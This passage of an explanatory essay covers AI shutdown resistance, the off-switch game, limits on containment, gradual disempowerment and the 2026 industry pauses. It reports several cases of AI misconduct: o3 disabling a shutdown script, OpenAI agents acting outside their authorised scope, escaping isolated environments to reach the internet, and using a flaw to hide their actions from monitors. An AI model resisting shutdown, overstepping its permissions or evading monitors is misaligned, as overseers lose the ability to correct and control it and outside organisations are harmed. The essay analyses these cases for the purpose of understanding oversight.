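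A better objection is that nobody picks an AI's goals at random. If developers can train a system to accept shutdown, it doesn't matter how many other possible goals would have made it resist. The theorem also concerns agents that choose perfectly, whereas training produces systems with a mixture of habits, and Turner has since warned against using it as evidence about real systems. In *Instrumental Divergence*, J. Dmitri Gallow (2024) accepted random goals for the sake of argument and found that such agents are biased towards preserving their desires, leaving less to chance and keeping more choices for later. He found no general bias towards the rest of Bostrom's list, and thought his results gave weak support, at best, to Bostrom's fear of a catastrophe.

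Experiments provide some evidence too. In 2025 the research group Palisade gave AI models mathematics problems and warned them that a script might shut down their computer before they finished. In some runs OpenAI's o3 disabled the script, despite instructions to allow the shutdown. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda (2025) repeated the experiment with clearer instructions, which said that shutdown took priority over the problems, and the resistance disappeared.

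The models, then, probably resisted shutdown because it would have stopped them from finishing the task, not because they had a goal of survival. This is the mechanism Omohundro described, so the result is only partly reassuring. It suggests that resistance can arise without anyone intending it, but also that developers could remove it in this case by writing better instructions. Neither experiment can show what a system would do if it understood its situation much better and had a real chance of succeeding.

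### The off-switch game

Good's claim about the "last invention" depended on the machine being docile. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and colleagues, 2017) examines when a machine would have reason to be docile. In the paper, a machine's goal is to satisfy a particular person's preferences, but it is uncertain what they are. It can take an action immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide whether to switch the machine off.

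Suppose the machine thinks the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4.

- If it acts, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2.
- If it switches itself off, the value is 0.
- If it defers to a person who knows the action's real value, that person allows a good action and prevents a bad one. The expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

The machine does best by letting the person control the off switch. It defers even though no rule requires it to obey, because the person has information it lacks, and the person's decision to switch it off is evidence that its action was bad.

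The machine has no incentive to defer when it is certain. If it is sure that the action is worth +10, acting and deferring both yield 10, because the person can't tell it anything new. People also make mistakes, and the last column below shows how often the person can choose wrongly before deferring stops being the machine's best option.

| Machine's confidence that the action is good | Act | Switch off | Defer to a person who never errs | Deferring is best if the person errs less than |
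|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 0 | 6 | 43% of the time |
| 90% | 7 | 0 | 9 | 18% of the time |
| 99% | 9.7 | 0 | 9.9 | 2% of the time |
| 100% | 10 | 0 | 10 | Never |

A machine that is 99% confident should therefore ignore anyone who makes the wrong decision more than about one time in fifty. This would be fine if its confidence were justified, but a machine that is confidently wrong would ignore people too. Ryan Carey (2018) showed in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that errors in the machine's model of what people value can remove its reason to defer. Learning can have the same effect even without errors. As the machine observes people, it becomes more certain of what they want and has less to gain from asking. Yudkowsky calls this the problem of fully updated deference.

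The game refutes the strongest claim about resistance, that every sufficiently capable machine with a goal must resist shutdown. But it doesn't show how to build a machine that keeps the right amount of uncertainty. Companies also don't build today's language models around an explicit estimate of what a person wants, so it is unclear how well the result applies to them.

### Can people check or confine an AI?

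If an AI might resist being stopped, people would want to know whether it is dangerous before running it. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian, Fernández Anta and colleagues, 2021) uses a proof by contradiction to argue that no general method can determine this.

1. Suppose a checker could examine any program and always tell correctly whether running it would harm people.
2. Take any harmless program, and write a second one that runs the first and does something harmful if the first ever finishes.
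3. The second program causes harm only if the first one finishes.
4. The checker could therefore tell whether any harmless program ever finishes. Turing's work of 1936 implies that no program can do this in every case.

The impossibility proof is valid, but it concerns a checker that must give the right answer for every possible program. Engineers can instead build programs that are easy to check and refuse to run anything they can't verify. For example, a program that counts from one to ten clearly finishes, even though no checker can decide whether every program does. Researchers have proved mathematically that the seL4 operating system kernel meets its specification. The impossibility proof also applies to spreadsheets as much as to superintelligence, and it doesn't prevent anyone from turning off a program whose behaviour they failed to predict.

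This reply is less reassuring because companies do not build AI to be checkable. A large language model consists of billions of numbers adjusted during training, and nobody can yet determine from them what the model will do. Nobody has written a definition of "harm to people" precise enough to use in a proof, either. These obstacles are practical, so research might remove them, which it could not do if a theorem had proved checking impossible.

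Vinge also thought confinement would fail because an AI could think so much faster than its keepers. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. Each minute for the masters would give the prisoner almost two years to think, and Vinge had little doubt that the prisoner would come up with "helpful advice" that also happened to bring freedom. The masters could protect themselves by asking only narrow questions and distrusting long answers, but the prisoner would then be much less useful to them. A rival who listened to more advice would gain an advantage, so competition would discourage this caution.

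### Could society do without it?

Butler recognised in his letter that a technology can become impossible to abandon once people organise their lives around it, even if no one resists or loses a race. But he was wrong to treat people's inability to destroy all machines as proof that machines already rule them. People couldn't give up farming either, because billions would starve, but that doesn't mean farming rules them.

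In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas, Ammann and colleagues (2025) develop this into an argument about AI. They note that economies, governments and cultures serve human interests partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI does this work better and more cheaply, companies and governments that keep relying on people fall behind, and those that remain have less reason to care what people want. The argument doesn't require any AI system to deceive people or seize power.

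As a rough comparison, a government that gets most of its money from oil depends less on its citizens' consent than one that has to tax their wages. People who lose economic power also have less money to spend on politics, and their weaker political influence makes it harder to pass laws that would restore their economic position. Voting might continue, but with less and less effect.

Switching back also becomes harder with time. A hospital that uses AI to read a tenth of its scans can return to human radiologists within days. If AI has read every scan for twenty years, the radiologists will have retired, nobody will have trained new ones, and replacing them would take about a decade. People could still turn the system off, but patients would die if they did. "Impossible to stop" then means that stopping the AI would do more harm than anyone would accept. More limited changes, such as keeping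 some human radiologists in training, would still be possible.

Several things could prevent this disempowerment. A slow process gives people time to notice it and pass laws, unlike the sudden one Wiener feared. Reliable AI might also help ordinary citizens understand and defend their interests. And the argument works fully only if AI replaces nearly everyone, because people keep bargaining power as long as they do some essential part of the work. A few hundred air traffic controllers, for example, can ground a country's flights by going on strike. Kulveit and his colleagues would reply that competition pushes each company and government to end its remaining dependence on human workers, even if all of them dislike the overall result.

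For now, people and machines depend on each other. Butler noted that machines relied on people even to reproduce, and thought this would continue until they could reproduce by themselves. AI still needs people to build chip factories and repair power stations, so a system that destroyed or paralysed society today would soon stop running. It might, however, get what it needed by paying or persuading people instead of fighting them. AI's need for human labour will no longer protect people once robots can maintain the whole supply chain.

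### When does it become too late?

If any of these mechanisms works, people will at some point lose the ability to change the outcome, and this may happen well before the outcome itself. Bostrom suggested a version of this idea in his 1998 comment on Vinge, writing that the future might contain a fairly small number of "tracks". Once events are on a track, they move inexorably towards the world that best satisfies a particular set of values. Bostrom expected a superintelligence to keep its makers' values and to have the power to reshape the world to fit them, so those values would decide the track.

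The point of no return would not necessarily be a disaster. If the makers had good values and made no serious mistake, people might be glad that nobody could reverse the result. Bostrom's tracks also depend on one set of values winning. If many systems with different values keep competing, the future may keep changing direction for as long as they do.

Kokotajlo (2020), in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, argued that people who plan around AI should care about the point of no return and not the takeover itself. He defined it as the day when people working to reduce the risk from AI lose the ability to reduce it significantly. This could happen years before anyone deploys superhuman AI or the world economy starts doubling every four years. He described three ways it might come early:

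- A company is close to deploying a superhuman AI that doesn't share human goals, nobody knows how to fix it, and others are about to build their own. Persuading one company to stop would then achieve little.
- Many narrow AI systems spread through the economy. Their capabilities improve faster than research on safety, and economic and political pressure prevents anyone from changing course.
- AI tools for persuasion divide people into hostile ideological camps that can no longer have a serious discussion about the risk.

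The first combines competition with speed, and the second is close to gradual disempowerment. The third differs from both because people lose the ability to agree on a decision while they still have the power to carry it out. It requires only persuasive AI systems, which could exist long before human-level AI.

Kokotajlo applied this idea to choosing a career. Someone who expects the point of no return in five years gains nothing from a plan that takes ten years to produce results, even if human-level AI is fifteen years away. But the date depends on whose abilities we mean, because a small group of researchers might lose all its influence while a large government could still shut down data centres.

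People may also lose influence gradually. If their ability to change the outcome halves every two years, it falls to 10% of its initial level after 6.6 years and 1% after 13.3 years, but never reaches zero. Any date for the loss of influence then depends on a chosen threshold, as does the date of a singularity on an exponential curve. Kokotajlo allowed for a gradual loss, though his title refers to a single day.

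Even a sharp point of no return would be very hard to recognise at the time, because whether it has passed depends on what people could still do, including things nobody has thought of yet. The comparison with a black hole fits well here, since the position of an event horizon also depends on what happens later. People who wrongly believe the point is still ahead will waste some effort, while those who wrongly believe it has passed may give up when they still have a chance to stop AI.

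## Has anyone been able to stop or slow AI development so far?

Companies stopped some of their own AI training several times in 2026, mostly for a few weeks. Nobody has stopped a leading AI company altogether or visibly slowed the field. Vinge's claim that competition makes the singularity unstoppable is about the whole field, so pauses at individual companies can't refute it, though they do refute the stronger claim that competition prevents any company from stopping anything.

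A deployed system is easy to stop if it runs on its maker's computers. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there for about four weeks. Companies also routinely retire old models. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) warns programmers that retirements due in December may affect code they already run, a mild example of how relying on a model makes switching it off disruptive. A company can interrupt a training run just as easily, because it can save the progress and restart later. A government would need legal power over a whole company to stop it against its will, and several governments would have to act together to stop the field.

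### Recombinant DNA and the 2023 letter

The best-known pause in a promising field of research began in July 1974. Eleven American scientists, led by the biochemist Paul Berg, asked colleagues around the world to put off two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. One kind would have given bacteria new toxins or new antibiotic resistance, and the other would have put DNA from animal viruses into them. By most accounts, scientists complied, although no law required it.

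The pause lasted about seven months. In February 1975 some 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions that matched the risk. For riskier experiments, they wanted sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. They still advised against a few experiments. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned these recommendations into rules for the research it funded, and it relaxed the rules over the following years as the feared accidents did not happen.

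This shows that competing researchers can agree to hold back, but doing so was easier for them than it would be for AI companies. Berg's group included several of the people who had invented the technique, the work depended heavily on public funding, and hardly anyone was selling a product yet. The researchers also paused only some experiments, and only until they had agreed on precautions.

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories wanted a pause that outsiders could verify, and wanted governments to impose one if the laboratories refused. More than 30,000 people signed, but the laboratories did not pause and governments did not make them. Google said in May that it was training its Gemini models. Elon Musk, who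 had signed, announced his own AI company in July.

In April 2023, Altman said OpenAI was not training GPT-5, so the company may have met part of the request without agreeing to it. Most signatories had no training run to stop, unlike Berg's colleagues, who gave up their own experiments. The letter's failure is therefore evidence that public pressure alone didn't work that year, but it is weaker evidence of what would happen if the companies themselves wanted to stop.

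### The pauses of 2026

By 2026 some of them did, at least for a while. The table lists the main pauses.

| Company | What it stopped | How long | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks, announced on 18 August | Smaller training runs, other research, products |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | Smaller training runs and tests |
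| Anthropic | Higher-risk training environments | Several weeks, disclosed on 31 August | Other training |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days, until 1 October | Releases of new products |
| OpenAI | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Permanently | Work on its successor |
| Anthropic | The start of pretraining for its next frontier model | At least six weeks, until January 2027 | Sales of current models |

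OpenAI's August pause came after its agents attacked Hugging Face and early signs suggested that its next model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a series of partial stops. The company first halted research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet, then restored them one at a time as it improved their isolation. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that work on customer products continued throughout.

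OpenAI had separately announced on 7 August that it would slow the development of Astra until it had the right safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no leading AI company had committed to slowing one of its own models for that reason before. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the large run restarted three weeks later, on 28 August, although the company was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September.

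The September pause covered more of OpenAI's work. On 25 September, OpenAI said publicly that it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026). ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* dates the resumption to 1 October, which puts the start of the pause at 20 September. OpenAI did not announce the resumption until 23 October, so for three weeks outsiders could easily have thought training was still paused.

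During a pause in training, a company can still sell models it has already trained. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and Luna on 22 September and GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September, both during the pause, according to its list of releases. The company described GPT-6.1 Sol as having "near-Astra intelligence" at a fifth of the price.

OpenAI scrapped a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in late September because it was not good enough at staying within its authorised scope and at telling users what it had done. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that its replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November, so customers waited about seven weeks longer for a better model.

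In mid-August, Anthropic said that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). On 31 August it disclosed that it had suspended its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks and had halted outside tests of its models' hacking ability. It released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. An Anthropic manager said the company had called for setting the pace of development, not a complete pause, according to UA.News' *Anthropic unveils Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

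The pretraining delay is the only one of these pauses known to be still in effect in December 2026. Amodei announced it on 30 November and said that no particular incident had caused it. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company wants time to improve its models' alignment and the security of its model weights, the files needed to run a copy of a model. It is also moving more than 100 technical staff away from frontier work. This may matter more than the delay, since a company that only postpones a run can use the extra weeks to prepare a better one.

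### How much time did the pauses buy?

If a company stops completely and then resumes at its old speed, each later milestone is delayed by the length of the pause. If the time horizon doubles every four months, an 11-day pause leaves the company about 6% below its own trend, and a six-week pause leaves it 21% below. These shortfalls are much smaller than the uncertainty in any forecast described earlier, so they are unlikely to be visible on a chart.

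Even that overstates the delay, because the pauses were partial. Researchers could keep developing ideas, and the companies kept getting more chips. If the world's AI computing power keeps doubling every seven months, it would grow to about 1.8 times its starting level during a six-month pause in training. The next training run could then be larger than the one it replaced and make up part of the lost time.

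New safeguards can delay a company's research by more than the pause in which it installs them. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed for the work it monitors. Its overall research will slow by less than that, but if it slowed by 10%, two years' work would take nearly three months longer. A rival that skipped the monitoring would gain that time, as Vinge expected when he argued that competitors would prefer the less restricted machine.

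None of this visibly slowed the field. All three big US AI companies released new flagship models between 9 and 18 November, according to TecAdmin, and Alibaba released Qwen4-Max in the same ten days. METR found that Anthropic's progress had sped up since October 2025, a period that includes the summer pauses. Progress might have been even faster without the pauses, but they were clearly too small to cancel the acceleration.

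### What the containment of AI agents shows

In 2026, AI agents from more than one company acted outside their authorised scope, and the companies contained them. People could therefore still switch off the most capable agents of the day once they noticed a problem. This counts against the claim that the point of no return had already passed, if that means the point at which AI can successfully resist shutdown.

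It is weaker evidence on whether people will notice problems in time. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that a review of past activity led OpenAI to warn more than 100 organisations about unauthorised actions by its agents. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI told them it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this.

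OpenAI also had teams of agents try to break out of its isolated research environments. The agents escaped, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses before it resumed training, and said it had found no route to the internet that agents could trivially use while concealing their activity. This is reassuring about these agents and routes, but a more capable agent might find a harder route.

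Under the procedure it described in August, OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting a serious problem. Staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and are expected to pause the work if they can't. An agent could therefore keep running for about an hour before staff pause it. For Astra, OpenAI added classifiers that stop suspicious activity automatically, much like the exchange's five-second trading pause in 2010, but they can stop only behaviour they recognise.

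### Who can hold a company to a pause?

Each company decided for itself when to start and end its pauses, whereas Berg's colleagues no longer had that freedom after 1976 if they wanted public funding.

Anthropic had once made a firmer commitment, pledging to pause training if it lacked adequate safeguards. It removed the pledge from its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Semafor and Transformer reported at the time that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, which is the reasoning of the prisoner's dilemma. Yet nine months later, without the pledge, Anthropic delayed its next model. A company can still pause after dropping a promise to do so, but outsiders can't count on it.

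The US government could impose a pause but has shown no wish to. President Trump said in September that the country was not going to be "putting on brakes", and accused those who want them of trying to stop US progress because the country is ahead of China. On 29 September he and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. In November Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, though he also said people had to watch the technology carefully.

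Some politicians want stronger action. VOA quotes Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman, as saying that Congress must urgently pause advanced AI development and ban artificial superintelligence, and that this "can't wait until 2027". Trump's refusal makes a US halt unlikely while he is president, but the government still has the power to impose one.

### Proposals to slow down together

Several groups have proposed that companies or countries slow down at the same time, so that nobody loses by slowing down first. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that it can be done safely. Hinton, Bengio and people from across American politics signed it.

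The ban would leave most uses of AI alone, which is probably why it attracted such varied support. It would be hard to apply, because nobody can be sure beforehand which training run will produce a superintelligence. Regulators would have to limit something they can measure, such as the size of training runs, and any limit would catch some harmless systems and might miss a dangerous one.

The proposals of 2026 came from inside the companies. In July, employees published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", and on 12 September Amodei published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed three steps: outside evaluators working within the companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic immediately committed to the evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

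Evaluators don't slow AI development by themselves, but they could let each company check whether its rivals had really paused. METR couldn't verify OpenAI's repairs, which shows that the companies were still far from that kind of checking in October. Amodei's other two steps can't start until rivals and governments agree to them.

The United States and China can evidently agree on some limits on AI while they compete, but they have not agreed to slow its development. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that the two countries agreed in September to a dialogue that would meet by November. When Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen that month, they agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. No written statement from the talks included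 this. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that Bessent also said the agreement had nothing to do with the competition for AI supremacy.

### Could governments enforce a halt?

If governments did agree, they could control the supply of chips. The Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of the leading AI processors. A few governments could therefore cut off nearly all new supply.

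The largest training runs are also hard to hide. OpenAI trained Astra with more than 100,000 processors at one of its Stargate sites, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). If each processor and its cooling draw 1.5 kilowatts, they draw 150 megawatts in total, about as much as 125,000 average American homes. Such a site is visible in satellite images, and the electricity company knows about it.

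An inspector who knows where a data centre is may still not know whether it is training a new model or answering customers' questions. The same chips can do both, and in reinforcement learning a model spends much of its time producing answers, so the two look alike from outside. To distinguish them, inspectors would need access to the computers or to records that the operator couldn't falsify. Even if the supply of new chips were cut off, everyone would still have the ones they already own.

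US export controls show both the strength of this method and its gaps. Bessent said that China was probably many years behind in making its own chips, though he had an interest in saying that the controls worked. The controls also give China a reason to catch up, and it has ordered few of the second-tier Nvidia chips it is still allowed to buy. Chinese companies could also rent computing power in other countries, which the Commerce Department moved to restrict on 16 November. Such renting would be a problem for any halt that left out some countries.

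A halt becomes harder to enforce as training becomes more efficient. If a model needs 100,000 chips today and training efficiency triples every year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume for AI software, the same model would need about 1,200 chips in four years. Those chips would draw less than two megawatts and fit unnoticed in an ordinary data centre. If efficiency improves only 1.5-fold a year, the rate that Gundlach and colleagues estimated for small models, it would still need about 20,000 chips. Governments would therefore have to keep lowering any limit on the size of training runs, or also restrict research on algorithms, which people can do with little equipment. A halt would itself slow some of that research, because researchers would have fewer large experiments to learn from.

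All eight of the November models that TecAdmin lists are closed, so their makers can still withdraw them. Limits are harder to enforce on open-weight models, whose makers publish the weights for anyone to download. Once a company has published a model's weights, it can't recall the copies, and anyone with enough chips can run or retrain them. A government could still prevent the release of a more capable model, and could restrict the data centres needed to run a large one for many users. But it would have to act before publication to prevent a particular model from spreading, so the point of no return for that model can come on a known date, long before anyone builds superintelligence.
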